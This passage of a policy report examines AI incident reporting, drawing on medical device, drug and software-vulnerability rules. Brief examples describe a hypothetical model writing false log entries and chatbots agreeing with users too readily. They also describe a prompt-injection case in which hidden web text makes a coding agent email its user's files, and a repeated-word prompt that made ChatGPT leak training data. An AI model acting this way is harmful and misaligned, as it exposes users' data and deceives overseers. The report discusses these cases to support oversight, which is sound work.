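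| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours' downtime for services that support critical functions |
| Geography | An effect in two or more member states |
| Data | A loss or corruption of data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to comply with regulation |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

Smaller incidents count together as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

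- they have occurred at least twice within six months;
- they have the same apparent root cause;
- together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

Firms must check for such groups every month, though the rule exempts the smallest firms and some others. The Commission reasons that repeated small failures with one cause can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

For example, a faulty update might interrupt a bank's payments four times in five months. Each failure lasts an hour, stops 30,000 customers from paying and costs the bank €30,000. If 30,000 is under 10% of the bank's customers and few people complain, no single failure meets a threshold. But if each failure affects different customers, the four together affect 120,000 people and cost €120,000. That meets two thresholds, so the bank must report them.

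The EU has a nearly identical rule for significant cybersecurity incidents at other organisations, in Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024). Grouping incidents is therefore already established in European law, and legislators could add it to AI rules with little new drafting.

Grouping would have worked well for Grok because the images shared an obvious cause, a single new feature with a known launch date. At the average rate implied by the campaign group's estimate, Grok would have passed a threshold of 100,000 sexualised images in about nine hours. Grouping would also suit the pharmacy chatbot, because the same faulty update could have harmed a few customers at each of several companies.

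A shared cause is harder to define when no particular component has failed. Many harmful conversations might happen because the model agrees with users too readily. A developer could then put almost every complaint about bad advice into one permanent incident, or argue that each conversation had its own cause and group nothing. Gomez and colleagues distinguish technical, capability and contextual causes, with a different time window for each. Paeth and colleagues recommend a stricter test, under which "variants" of a known incident must involve the same systems, share the same causes and produce similar harms. This test would be easier to enforce but would miss a fault that had spread to several models.

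A single developer may also see only part of a pattern. A pro-Russian network of more than 280 websites planted propaganda in material used to train AI. An audit cited by Gomez and colleagues found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. Each developer could have grouped its own cases without learning that the others had the same problem. A regulator would have to group the reports again across companies, which is possible only if the companies use the same categories.

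### Reporting a change in the rate

Grouping works poorly for harm that is always present. Some ChatGPT users will show signs of psychosis every week, so a threshold set at a fixed number of cases will either always be exceeded or never be reached. Gomez and colleagues call these situations "standing conditions" and propose reporting abnormal changes in them. Banks already do something similar when they monitor fraud losses against a normal level and escalate if losses exceed a set tolerance.

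Their proposal has three steps:

1. Developers and regulators agree on categories of harm, so that "signs of psychosis" means the same thing at every company.
2. Developers measure each category continuously. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures were one-off pieces of research.
3. Someone sets a tolerance for each category, and the developer reports when the rate jumps, rises for a sustained period or crosses a fixed limit.

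Suppose a developer samples 1 million users each week, and the normal rate of possible psychosis or mania is 0.07%. It should expect 700 cases a week. The standard deviation, which measures how much that number varies by chance, is √(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of users and p is the rate, or about 26 cases. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the expected number would sound at about 780 cases, a rise of 11%.

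Chance alone would set off this alarm about once in 14 years. But a developer that monitored 50 categories of harm in the same way would have a false alarm roughly every 15 weeks. The size of the sample matters even more:

| Users sampled per week | Expected cases | Standard deviation | Alarm sounds near | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 2.6 | 15 | More than double |
| 100,000 | 70 | 8.4 | 95 | 36% |
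| 1 million | 700 | 26 | 780 | 11% |
| 100 million | 70,000 | 264 | 70,800 | 1% |

A small sample would miss a serious deterioration, while a very large one would trigger reports of changes too small to matter. A regulator would need to specify the sample size and the smallest rise worth reporting. The calculation assumes that users are independent, but a holiday or a frightening news story could affect many of them in the same week. A developer should therefore check how much the count has varied in the past before relying on the formula.

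#### When the classifier changes

A developer can't ask clinicians to read a million users' conversations, so a classifier has to find the cases. Suppose 400 of the million users have symptoms and the classifier finds 300 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.04% of the other users, which adds 400 false cases, for a total of 700. The developer then installs a new version that finds the same 300 real cases but wrongly flags 0.05% of the other users. The total rises to 800 and sets off the alarm, even though the number of users with symptoms hasn't changed.

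This is a realistic danger. OpenAI wrote that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, that it has to tolerate some false positives, and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. Even the clinicians OpenAI asked to judge whether the model's responses in these conversations were acceptable agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

A better classifier could also hide a real increase by removing false positives just as true cases rise. The simplest safeguard is to run the old and new versions on the same conversations for several weeks and report both counts. Clinicians could label a small random sample by hand each month as a separate check.

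A real increase in the count can still have several explanations. Sharma and colleagues applied one classifier to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that potentially harmful conversations became more common, especially from about June 2025. A changed classifier can't explain this trend. But they could not tell whether the model had changed, users had become more willing to discuss their problems, or different people were submitting ratings. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, which suggests the releases were not the only cause.

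An alarm therefore justifies an investigation but is a poor basis for a fine. The developer could send a short notice when the alarm sounds, listing any recent changes to the model, the classifier and the user population, and explain the cause later if it finds one.

### Finding groups that suffer more than others

An overall rate can stay normal while one group of users is doing much worse. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find such groups from individual complaints. A related paper, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), argues that many reporting systems have had little effect because they collect complaints without any plan for combining them.

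The method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. If teenagers are 10% of users but submit 20% of reports, they are overrepresented by a factor of two. The method flags a group when the evidence shows that this factor exceeds a chosen limit, β.

A group may be overrepresented in reports only because it complains more readily. Dai and colleagues account for this by assuming that the group files at most b times as many reports per harmful event as the average user. If the group is overrepresented by a factor of at least β, its true risk is then at least β/b times the average. For example, if the test shows that teenagers are overrepresented by a factor of at least two, and they report at most 1.25 times as readily as the average user, their risk is at least 1.6 times the average.

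Reports arrive one at a time, and an ordinary statistical test repeated after each report would eventually raise a false alarm. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which limit the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group. In their experiments, they set this limit at 10% and divided it equally among the groups tested. One version of the test tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets, with each report, that a group is overrepresented. If the group is not overrepresented, the gambler's money should not grow on average. With 29 groups, the test flags a group once the gambler's money has grown 290-fold.

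They first applied the tests to American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. All the tests identified men aged 18 to 29 first, after between 34 and 111 reports, depending on the test and the value of β (2, 2.5 or 3). They would have raised an alarm between 22 February and 20 April 2021. The researchers ran the tests in retrospect, when they already knew that myocarditis was the condition to look for.

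Their other experiment used real data on mortgage applications but simulated the complaints. With 115 groups and β at 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 403 to 638 reports, and the groups it flagged first had about 1.65 to 1.7 times the average risk of an unjustified refusal. With β at 1.8, the test needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports. The results also depended on who complained. When applicants with poor finances were the most likely to report and β was 1.6, one of the faster tests flagged groups whose average risk was only 5% above normal.

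For chatbots, the developer would need to know what share of its users belongs to each group, which is difficult for age and much harder for mental illness. The method would also miss a model that misled every group equally often, because no group would be overrepresented. And it depends on people recognising that something has gone wrong, which many users in the Anthropic study did not. The method is best suited to harms that users notice, such as discrimination or dangerous medical advice, and could supplement a measured rate but not replace it.

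### Who sets the baseline?

Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed categories and monitoring, developers will in effect set their own baselines. Developers have an obvious interest in setting high ones. They could start measuring just after a bad month, or recalculate the baseline so often that a gradual increase never looks abnormal. If the rate in the worked example rose by 1% a week, an alarm that compared each week with the last would never sound, even though the rate would be 68% higher after a year. An alarm that used a fixed baseline would sound in the eleventh week.

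The regulator should therefore approve the baseline and any change to it, though it would still depend on the developers for data. Comparing several developers would help, since a rate that one company considers normal may be twice its competitors'. But the companies' users differ. A companionship chatbot will probably attract more distressed users than one for programmers, so its developer may report a higher rate even if both chatbots respond equally well.

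An even more serious weakness is that a rule covering only changes in the rate never requires a report when the rate is high but steady, even if 560,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania every week. A fixed ceiling would solve this in principle, but nobody has established what it should be, and a developer already above it would be in breach every week.

A ceiling makes more sense for the model's behaviour than for its users' health, because a developer can't control how many distressed people use its chatbot but can reduce how often the chatbot confirms their delusions. OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model cut unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. It did not say what share of responses in real use remained unsatisfactory, which a regulator would need to know to judge whether the improvement was enough.

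Rules should probably require developers to report the level of each harm periodically, whether or not it has changed, and to give prompt notice of a sudden rise. The periodic reports would let a regulator question a steady rate and ask for a lower one as models improve.

### Should harm to children or ill users count for more?

Gomez and colleagues propose adjusting an incident's severity for the vulnerability of the people affected. The same words from a chatbot can be harmless to most people and dangerous to someone with psychosis, and the law already treats sexual images of children differently from those of adults. Developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but they don't use this information when they score incidents.

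The Grok figures show why a simple total is inadequate. Children appeared in 101 of the 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, or 0.8%. Doubling the number of images of children would have raised the total by less than 1%, far too little to trigger a report. Counting each such image ten times would help only slightly, and any weight would be arbitrary. A separate count with a much lower threshold would be simpler and more sensitive. For sexual images of children, the threshold could reasonably be a single image.

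Separate counts are harder to use for psychological harm, because smaller groups give noisier results. If 30,000 of the million sampled users were teenagers and their rate was also 0.07%, the developer would expect 21 cases a week, and the alarm would sound only after a rise of about 65%. The developer could reduce this problem by sampling more teenagers, or by adding up cases over several weeks, though the warning would then come later.

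Privacy is the main objection. To count harm to ill users separately, a developer has to infer who is ill, and many people would not want a chatbot company to keep such a record. Sharma and colleagues used a tool that classified and summarized conversations without showing researchers the raw text, so a developer can estimate rates without having staff read individual conversations. But the tool rated each conversation in isolation and could not follow one person over time. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its safeguards, which work mainly on single exchanges and may miss harm that builds up over many conversations.

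## What do reports on medical devices and drugs teach?

Health regulators have collected reports of harm for decades and have dealt with several problems that AI regulators now face. The American rule on medical devices requires manufacturers to report some dangerous faults even if no one has been hurt. Drug regulators can find a pattern in thousands of reports without knowing how many people took the drug. But in both fields, many reports arrive late, lack basic facts or are never filed.

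### The American device rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first required manufacturers and importers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions in 1984. In 1990 Congress extended the duty to hospitals and other places that use devices to make reporting more complete, according to FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Reporting* (2005).

The current rule for manufacturers is in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report after it receives information that "reasonably suggests" either of the following:

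- its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury;
- its device has malfunctioned, and the same fault, if it happened again in that device or a similar one, would be likely to play a part in killing or seriously injuring someone.

An injury is serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage that is more than trivial, or needs treatment to prevent such damage. The words "may have" mean that the manufacturer must report even without proof. Users' mistakes also count if they lead to a death or serious injury. FDA's guidance document *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) explains that such mistakes often reflect poor labelling or a confusing interface.

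The 30-day reporting period normally starts when any employee learns of the event. If a similar rule covered AI, the company's reporting period could start when a support agent read a customer's complaint.

A shorter limit of five working days applies when the manufacturer must act to prevent "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health". The period starts only when a manager of technical or regulatory staff, or someone who handles adverse event reports, realises that action is necessary. According to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit*, that person may realise this from a trend analysis, so a series of events can lead to an urgent report even if no single event seemed urgent.

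The FDA can also write to a manufacturer and demand five-day reports on all later events of the same kind for a set period. This lets a regulator worried about one fault get faster reports about it without changing the rule for everyone else.

Manufacturers must investigate each event, ask the hospital for missing details, and send a supplementary report within 30 days of receiving new information. If they decide that they need not report an event, they must keep their reasons on file for at least two years. The American state laws on AI do not require developers to update their reports or to record decisions not to report.

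### How the recurrence test catches near misses

The device rule covers many near misses without using the term. The FDA presumes that a malfunction will happen again, so the manufacturer only has to consider what the next one could do. Under FDA guidance, a malfunction is reportable if the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence is "not remote", which is a lower bar than the rule's word "likely" suggests. This holds even if the first patient was unharmed. For example, when a health worker notices a malfunction and steps in before it can hurt the patient, the manufacturer must still report it if a recurrence would be likely to cause serious harm.

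Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found just two reports about a hospital system that lets staff monitor patients' vital signs remotely. Both described emergency alerts that had failed to reach the right people. Neither failure had severe consequences for a patient, but another failure like them could. A rule that required reports only after an injury would have missed both.

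The recurrence test is also more precise than a duty to report anything that "could have" caused serious harm. The manufacturer starts with a fault that occurred and asks a doctor, nurse or biomedical engineer what would probably happen if it recurred. Earlier complaints and laboratory tests can help answer that question.

Once a device malfunction has contributed to a death or serious injury, the FDA presumes that the same malfunction could do so again, and the manufacturer must report every recurrence. The manufacturer can normally stop reporting these recurrences after two years without another death or serious injury, or sooner if it persuades the FDA that the remaining risk is remote.

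The rule still does not cover some near misses. If a nurse misreads a confusing screen, enters the wrong dose and corrects it in time, the manufacturer does not have to report the event, because the device worked and nobody was seriously hurt. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, so a manufacturer may never hear of a fault that a nurse caught.

Suppose the same rule applied to the pharmacy chatbot, which told customers to take a weekly drug every day. If the first customer's complaint reached the developer on day three, the fault would become reportable then, even if that customer had noticed the mistake and taken nothing. The report would ordinarily be due by day 33. Once engineers reproduced the error on day eight, the five-day rule would probably move the deadline to around day 15. A patient dies on day nine, before either deadline. The recurrence test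 would start the duty early enough to matter, but the device deadlines are too long for a faulty update that reaches every customer at once.

The test also produces many reports. Manufacturers sent the FDA 4.4 million reports between September 2019 and December 2022, including 2.9 million about malfunctions, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. That is about 72,000 malfunction reports a month.

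### European deadlines for devices and AI

The AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems closely follow those in the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017.

| | EU device regulation | AI Act, Article 73 | US device rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary limit** | 15 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| **Death** | 10 days, also for an unexpected serious decline in health | 10 days | 30 days |
| **Most urgent cases** | 2 days for a serious threat to public health | 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure | 5 working days |

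The EU's medical device regulation and its AI Act define reportable incidents differently. The device regulation covers an incident that "led, might have led or might lead" to a death, a serious decline in health or a serious threat to public health. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had almost the same wording, but the final Act covers only incidents that lead to harm. A company that makes heart monitors in Europe must therefore report a dangerous fault even if a nurse caught it in time, while a company whose high-risk AI system has an equally dangerous fault outside medicine need not report it until someone is hurt.

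The device regulation also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of lesser incidents and expected side effects, if the rise could make the device's risks unacceptable when weighed against its benefits. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar approach for harms that are always present among chatbot users. The manufacturer must specify in advance how it will detect a rise and over what period, which gives it considerable influence over its own baseline. Gomez and colleagues warn of the same weakness in AI.

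### Serious and unexpected drug reactions

Drug companies can expect many bad reactions, because most drugs have known side effects and many of the people who take them are already ill. If every bad reaction required an urgent report, the FDA would struggle to notice a new danger. The American rule therefore requires urgent reports only for reactions that are both serious and unexpected.

A reaction to a drug is serious if it causes death, threatens life, puts someone in hospital or prolongs their stay, causes lasting disability or a birth defect, or is another medically important event. It is unexpected if the drug's current labelling does not list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form. For example, if the label lists only raised liver enzymes and a patient's liver fails, the failure is unexpected.

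The company must report a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 calendar days, even if it doubts that the drug was responsible. Most other reactions go into periodic reports, which are due every three months for the first three years after approval and yearly after that. For example, if a patient goes to hospital with bleeding that the label already describes, the company would normally include the case in a periodic report.

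### Finding a signal in the reports

A single report rarely proves that a drug caused a reaction, because the patient might have fallen ill anyway. Regulators therefore look for pairs of drug and reaction that appear in reports more often than expected. They call such a pair a signal, meaning a reason to investigate.

One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares how often a reaction appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all the others:

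| | Reports that name the reaction | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The drug in question** | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| **All other drugs** | 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% |

The ratio is 3% divided by 0.5%, or 6. At the rate for other drugs, only five of the 1,000 reports about this drug would have named the reaction.

Chance can produce a high ratio when there are few reports. The usual 95% confidence interval is found by dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × s), where s = √(1/30 − 1/1,000 + 1/500 − 1/100,000), or about 0.185. For the ratio of 6, the interval runs from about 4.2 to 8.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 3 reports out of 100, the ratio would still be 6, but the interval would widen to about 2 to 18.

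In 2001, Evans, Waller and Davis proposed treating a combination of drug and reaction as a signal if it had at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. (Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and in the example it is over 100.) They tried the rule on British reports about 15 new drugs and got 481 signals. About 70% were already known reactions, 13% were probably effects of the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation. Even with a well-chosen threshold, most signals are already known or probably not caused by the drug, and someone has to sort through them.

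#### Why the ratio is not a rate of harm

The 1,000 in the calculation are reports, not patients, so the 3% is not the share of patients who have the reaction, and the ratio of 6 does not mean that patients who take the drug are six times as likely to have it. The rate among patients depends on how many people took the drug. Thirty cases would be 3 in a million if 10 million people took it, but 3 in 1,000 if 10,000 did. The true number of cases is unknown, since many doctors and patients never report them.

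Publicity can change the ratio without any change in the drug. Suppose a newspaper article prompts doctors to report 60 more cases of the reaction that they would not otherwise have reported. The drug now has 90 such cases in 1,060 reports, and the ratio rises from 6 to 17.

Conversely, if patients send in 2,000 complaints about nausea, the reaction's share falls to 30 in 3,000 and its ratio drops to 2, although the reaction is as dangerous as before. If a drug made every kind of reaction ten times as common, each reaction's share of the reports would stay the same, so all the ratios would be near 1 and the drug would look normal.

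The main advantage of the proportional reporting ratio is that a regulator can calculate it from reports alone, without figures on use, which AI developers may be unwilling to share. However, it gives a weaker result than the method that Dai and colleagues developed for finding groups at higher risk, which requires the regulator to know each group's share of users.

### How complete are the records?

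Most drug reactions probably never reach a regulator. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review covered 37 studies in 12 countries that compared reported reactions with those found by other means. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and it was still 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs. At a rate of 94%, the 30 cases in the worked example would represent about 500 actual cases, but the rate varies too much from drug to drug to use as a correction.

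Reporting on devices may not be much better. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of health workers and found that 45% had come across harm or another adverse event involving a device, while 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from partly different sets of surveys, whose results varied widely, but most workers who had seen such an event probably never reported one.

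Manufacturers have a legal duty to report, and they do file millions of reports, but many are late. In the study that BMJ Group describes, the reports fell into these groups:

| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

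Manufacturers submitted about 600,000 reports that are known to be late, and 1,004 of them concerned deaths. The press release's figure of over 1.2 million late reports includes those with unusable dates, some of which may have been on time. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the known late reports, so a regulator could address much of the problem by pursuing a few companies. Lateness was more common for high-risk devices (22.4%) than for low-risk ones (6.9%).

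Even a prompt report can mislead. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, noted in its coverage of the study that manufacturers often file a patient's death as an injury or a malfunction. The FDA's database also doesn't mark which reports fell under the five-day rule, so outsiders cannot check whether manufacturers met the shorter deadline.

An editorial published with the study argued that reports should supplement active surveillance, in which researchers search routine health records for signs of harm. The FDA treats device reports as only one of several sources of evidence, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*.

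#### The reports that the public could not see

For two decades, the FDA's alternative summary reporting programme let some manufacturers send summaries of device problems to an internal database instead of filing individual reports in MAUDE, the public database. This reduced paperwork, but surgeons and researchers who searched MAUDE saw only part of the record.

*Hidden Harm*, a 2019 KFF Health News investigation, found that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the internal database since 2016. Douglas Kwazneski, a doctor interviewed for the investigation, surveyed leading surgeons after seeing a surgical stapler malfunction. More than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

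The FDA ended the programme and published the old records later that year. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* put the total at 5.7 million incidents. In *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*, ICIJ, an international group of investigative journalists, counted more than six million reports filed between 1999 and 2019. ICIJ had earlier found that breast implant manufacturers had used summaries to conceal thousands of apparent injuries, a number that rose to more than 350,000 after further FDA disclosures.

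Summaries are still a sensible way to handle many similar reports. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* describes a newer voluntary programme that has let some manufacturers report malfunctions in quarterly summaries since August 2018. But the failure of the older programme shows a risk in proposals to let AI developers combine near misses in periodic reports. A summary that gives no total, or that only the regulator can see, may make a common fault look rare to everyone else.

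### AI devices in the FDA's records

The FDA has authorised about a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. Reports about them are few compared with the millions in MAUDE, and they are hard to find because MAUDE has no code for AI. Researchers have to search by product and manufacturer. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 study of several countries' databases, describes the same problem elsewhere and reports that automated text analysis was not accurate enough to solve it.

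Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Of these reports, 857 (91%) described malfunctions, 84 described injuries and two described deaths. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a similar pattern in 489 reports, 458 of which described malfunctions. The 489 reports concerned only 36 of the 691 devices in the study. Without the recurrence test, the FDA would have had very few reports about AI devices.

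The reports were also concentrated in a few products. In the data that Babic and colleagues collected, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. The paper states that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, but in its table the four most-reported types of product account for only 82%. A product with many reports may have more users or a more conscientious manufacturer, so a high count doesn't show that it is dangerous. Nobody can tell which explanation is right, because MAUDE does not record how often people use each device.

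#### What went wrong

Many of the failures had little to do with AI. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports and classified only 108, about a quarter, as possibly involving the AI. Another 148 contained too little information to tell.

*From model failure to system harm* cites a separate set of 266 reports, of which 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses in which someone stepped in. Most concerned a single mammography machine, often its moving parts. Problems with how people used a device made up only 7% of the reports, but 56% of those problems harmed a patient, compared with 13% of problems with the device itself. For example, some people having heart attacks used a home heart monitor that could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and it showed a normal rhythm. At least one of them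 delayed going to hospital.

These percentages show that a test limited to malfunctions can miss an important source of danger, as in the case of the heart monitor, which worked as designed. They don't show that mistakes in use are more dangerous in general. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody, but not a harmless mistake by a user, so the rule makes the reported mistakes look more harmful.

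The categories in the reports can be misleading too. Both deaths in the data from Babic and colleagues involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither report suggested that the monitor was to blame. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly gave a patient a clear result. The manufacturer filed the event as an injury, but later traced the error to a human analyst, not the software.

#### What was missing

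Basic facts were missing more often from reports on AI devices than from device reports in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Occupation of the person reporting | 30% | 12.7% |

The location matters because an AI tool that works well in one hospital may perform badly in another with different patients. Manufacturers sometimes tried to get the missing information and failed. The glucose monitor's manufacturer recorded that one user refused to help it investigate and another never replied.

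Some failures cannot be seen in reports on individual patients. Suppose a device estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. The device is badly wrong, but no single case can prove it, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. The same is true of a device that is accurate overall but makes more mistakes with one ethnic group. To find these faults, someone has to compare many predictions with what happened.

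Babic and colleagues therefore propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the device is being used in new conditions. The updates would also cover tests of whether similar patients get similar results. Frequent software changes strengthen the case for these updates. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of AI devices for radiology had received new software versions.

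#### Recalls without warning

Recalls offer a rough check on whether reports give early warning. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them by August 2024. The researchers searched MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43.

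Some reports may exist under names that the search did not match, and a manufacturer can find a fault through its own testing before any user complains. But if reports were a dependable early warning, more of the recalled devices should have had a report. Speed also matters, because 43% of recalls in a study of 950 AI devices came within a year of authorisation, according to MedTech Dive.

In the records Ren and colleagues did find, problems with use were associated with recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such a problem on record, and 31 of the other 872. The paper concludes that these problems most often triggered recalls, but the data don't establish this, since a device with a usage problem on record may have been recalled for something else. Of the 43 recalled devices, 37 were of a type whose manufacturers are allowed to report malfunctions in summaries, so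 the least detailed reports may concern many of the devices that most need attention.

### What AI rules have borrowed, and what they could add

AI rules in Europe already copy several features of medical reporting, including most of the deadlines, a standard of reasonable suspicion rather than proof, and first reports that need not explain the cause. The American state laws copy much less, mainly the reasonable-belief test used in New York and Illinois.

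The recurrence test would be the most useful addition. A law could require a developer to report any malfunction that would be likely to cause a listed harm if it happened again in the same model or a similar one. How much this would catch depends on the list:

- With "death or serious injury" on the list, the developer would have to report the pharmacy chatbot's first wrong dose.
- With the EU's "serious harm to property" on it as well, there would be a good argument for reporting an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, because the next company might lose its data.
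- With only the American thresholds for catastrophic risk on it, the test would add little.

Theft of model weights would need its own entry, since a theft is not a malfunction. Experience with AI devices also suggests covering dangerous misunderstandings by users, such as relying on a chatbot for a task it cannot do, even when the model works as its developer intended.

Legislators could also give deployers a reporting duty, as the 1990 change did for hospitals. Hospitals have 10 working days to tell the manufacturer about a death or serious injury, and must also report deaths to the FDA. A similar rule would require the pharmacy chain to pass on what it learned about harmed customers. It should also cover serious near misses, unlike the hospital rule, which doesn't require hospitals to report malfunctions.

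The drug rule's distinction between expected and unexpected reactions could reduce the number of urgent reports. Developers already publish documents that list their models' known weaknesses. A listed failure could go into a periodic report, while a new or more severe one would need an urgent report. But a developer could write that its model "may give incorrect medical advice" and then treat every wrong dose the model recommends as expected. This is harder for drug companies because the FDA approves their labels, and a reaction that is more severe or specific than the label describes still counts as unexpected. An AI regulator would need similar control over the list of known weaknesses.

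A regulator could calculate proportional reporting ratios for AI by treating each version of a model as a separate drug. If 12% of the reports on a new version concerned wrong doses, compared with 1% for all other models, the ratio would be 12, which would suggest a problem with the update. But the reports would have to name the version, which New York's law does not require, and developers would have to use the same categories. The method also needs hundreds of reports, and a law that covers only catastrophes will never produce that many.

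The easiest feature to borrow from medical reporting rules is the record of decisions not to report. For example, a developer that found its model writing false log entries, and concluded that this did not materially increase catastrophic risk, would have to write down its reasons and keep the record. An official could later read it and compare it with other developers' decisions in similar cases.

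## What do records of software flaws, breaches and driving-software crashes teach?

Software companies sometimes have to report an attack on their product before it has hurt anyone, and carmakers have to report some crashes even if their driving software did not cause them. The AI laws make little use of either idea. A software report can be prompted by a flaw, by an attack that exploits a flaw, or by a circumstance accepted in place of proof of cause, such as a driving system being in use shortly before a crash.

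A hypothetical case shows how a software flaw differs from a breach. A company sells a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software for its user. Hidden text on a web page can make the agent email its user's files to a stranger. A researcher discovers this flaw in March, criminals start using it in May, and in June they steal the personal records of 3,000 people from one of the company's customers.

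### Numbering the flaw

Security researchers call a weakness in software a vulnerability, and it can be recorded even if all that has happened is that somebody has learned of it. Since 1999 there has been a public numbering system for vulnerabilities, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. Several hundred organisations, many of them software companies, can issue the numbers. The issuing organisation checks that the flaw is distinct from those already on record, reserves a number, and later publishes a short entry naming the product and the affected versions. A hospital, for example, can then look up whether it runs one of those versions.

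A software flaw can get a number even if it has harmed no one and is not severe. This threshold is much lower than any in the AI laws, but the system is largely voluntary. In most cases, it is legal to find a flaw and not report it.

Publishing an entry alerts attackers as well as users, so researchers mostly follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the company privately and hold back the details until it has a fix. A time limit stops the company from delaying forever. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, then publishes whether or not the fix is ready.

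Researchers have applied this practice to a chatbot. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that telling ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI about the flaw at the end of August and published in late November, 90 days later.

#### Too many flaws to analyse

A CVE entry often contains too little information to act on. NIST, the US standards agency, adds a severity score and a list of affected software to entries in its National Vulnerability Database, a step it calls enrichment. For two decades it tried to do this for every flaw, but it began to fall behind in early 2024. NIST (2026) acknowledged in April that it had been unable to clear the backlog.

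NIST enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*. But annual submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. Under the new policy, described in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026), NIST still lists every flaw but analyses only the highest-risk ones. It moved the backlogged entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", though users can request analysis of an entry by email.

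SecurityWeek reports that NIST now gives priority to flaws in software that federal agencies use, flaws in software the government classes as critical, and flaws listed in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American civilian cybersecurity agency, adds a flaw to this catalogue if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and users can do something about it.

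The catalogue works as a severity threshold that applies after a flaw is already on record. An AI regulator could do the same by accepting a short entry for every dangerous flaw in a model, and asking for a full analysis only when somebody had exploited the flaw or it had caused harm. The early entries would still be there when a pattern emerged. The drawback is that exploitation is a late signal. In the invented case, the coding agent's flaw would join the priority list in May at the earliest, when criminals were already using it, and only if somebody had noticed them.

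### Reporting the attack

The company that sells the coding agent would have had to report the May incident if it had happened on or after 11 September 2026, when the reporting rules in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect. The Act covers hardware and software products on the European market. Its technical requirements apply more than a year later, from December 2027 (NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms both dates).

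The main trigger is an "actively exploited vulnerability". Under the definition in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, a flaw counts once reliable evidence shows that somebody malicious has used it against a system without the owner's permission. The researcher's discovery in March would not qualify, since the researcher is not malicious and attacked nobody. The criminals' use of the flaw in May would qualify regardless of how much damage they did, because one proven use against one customer is enough.

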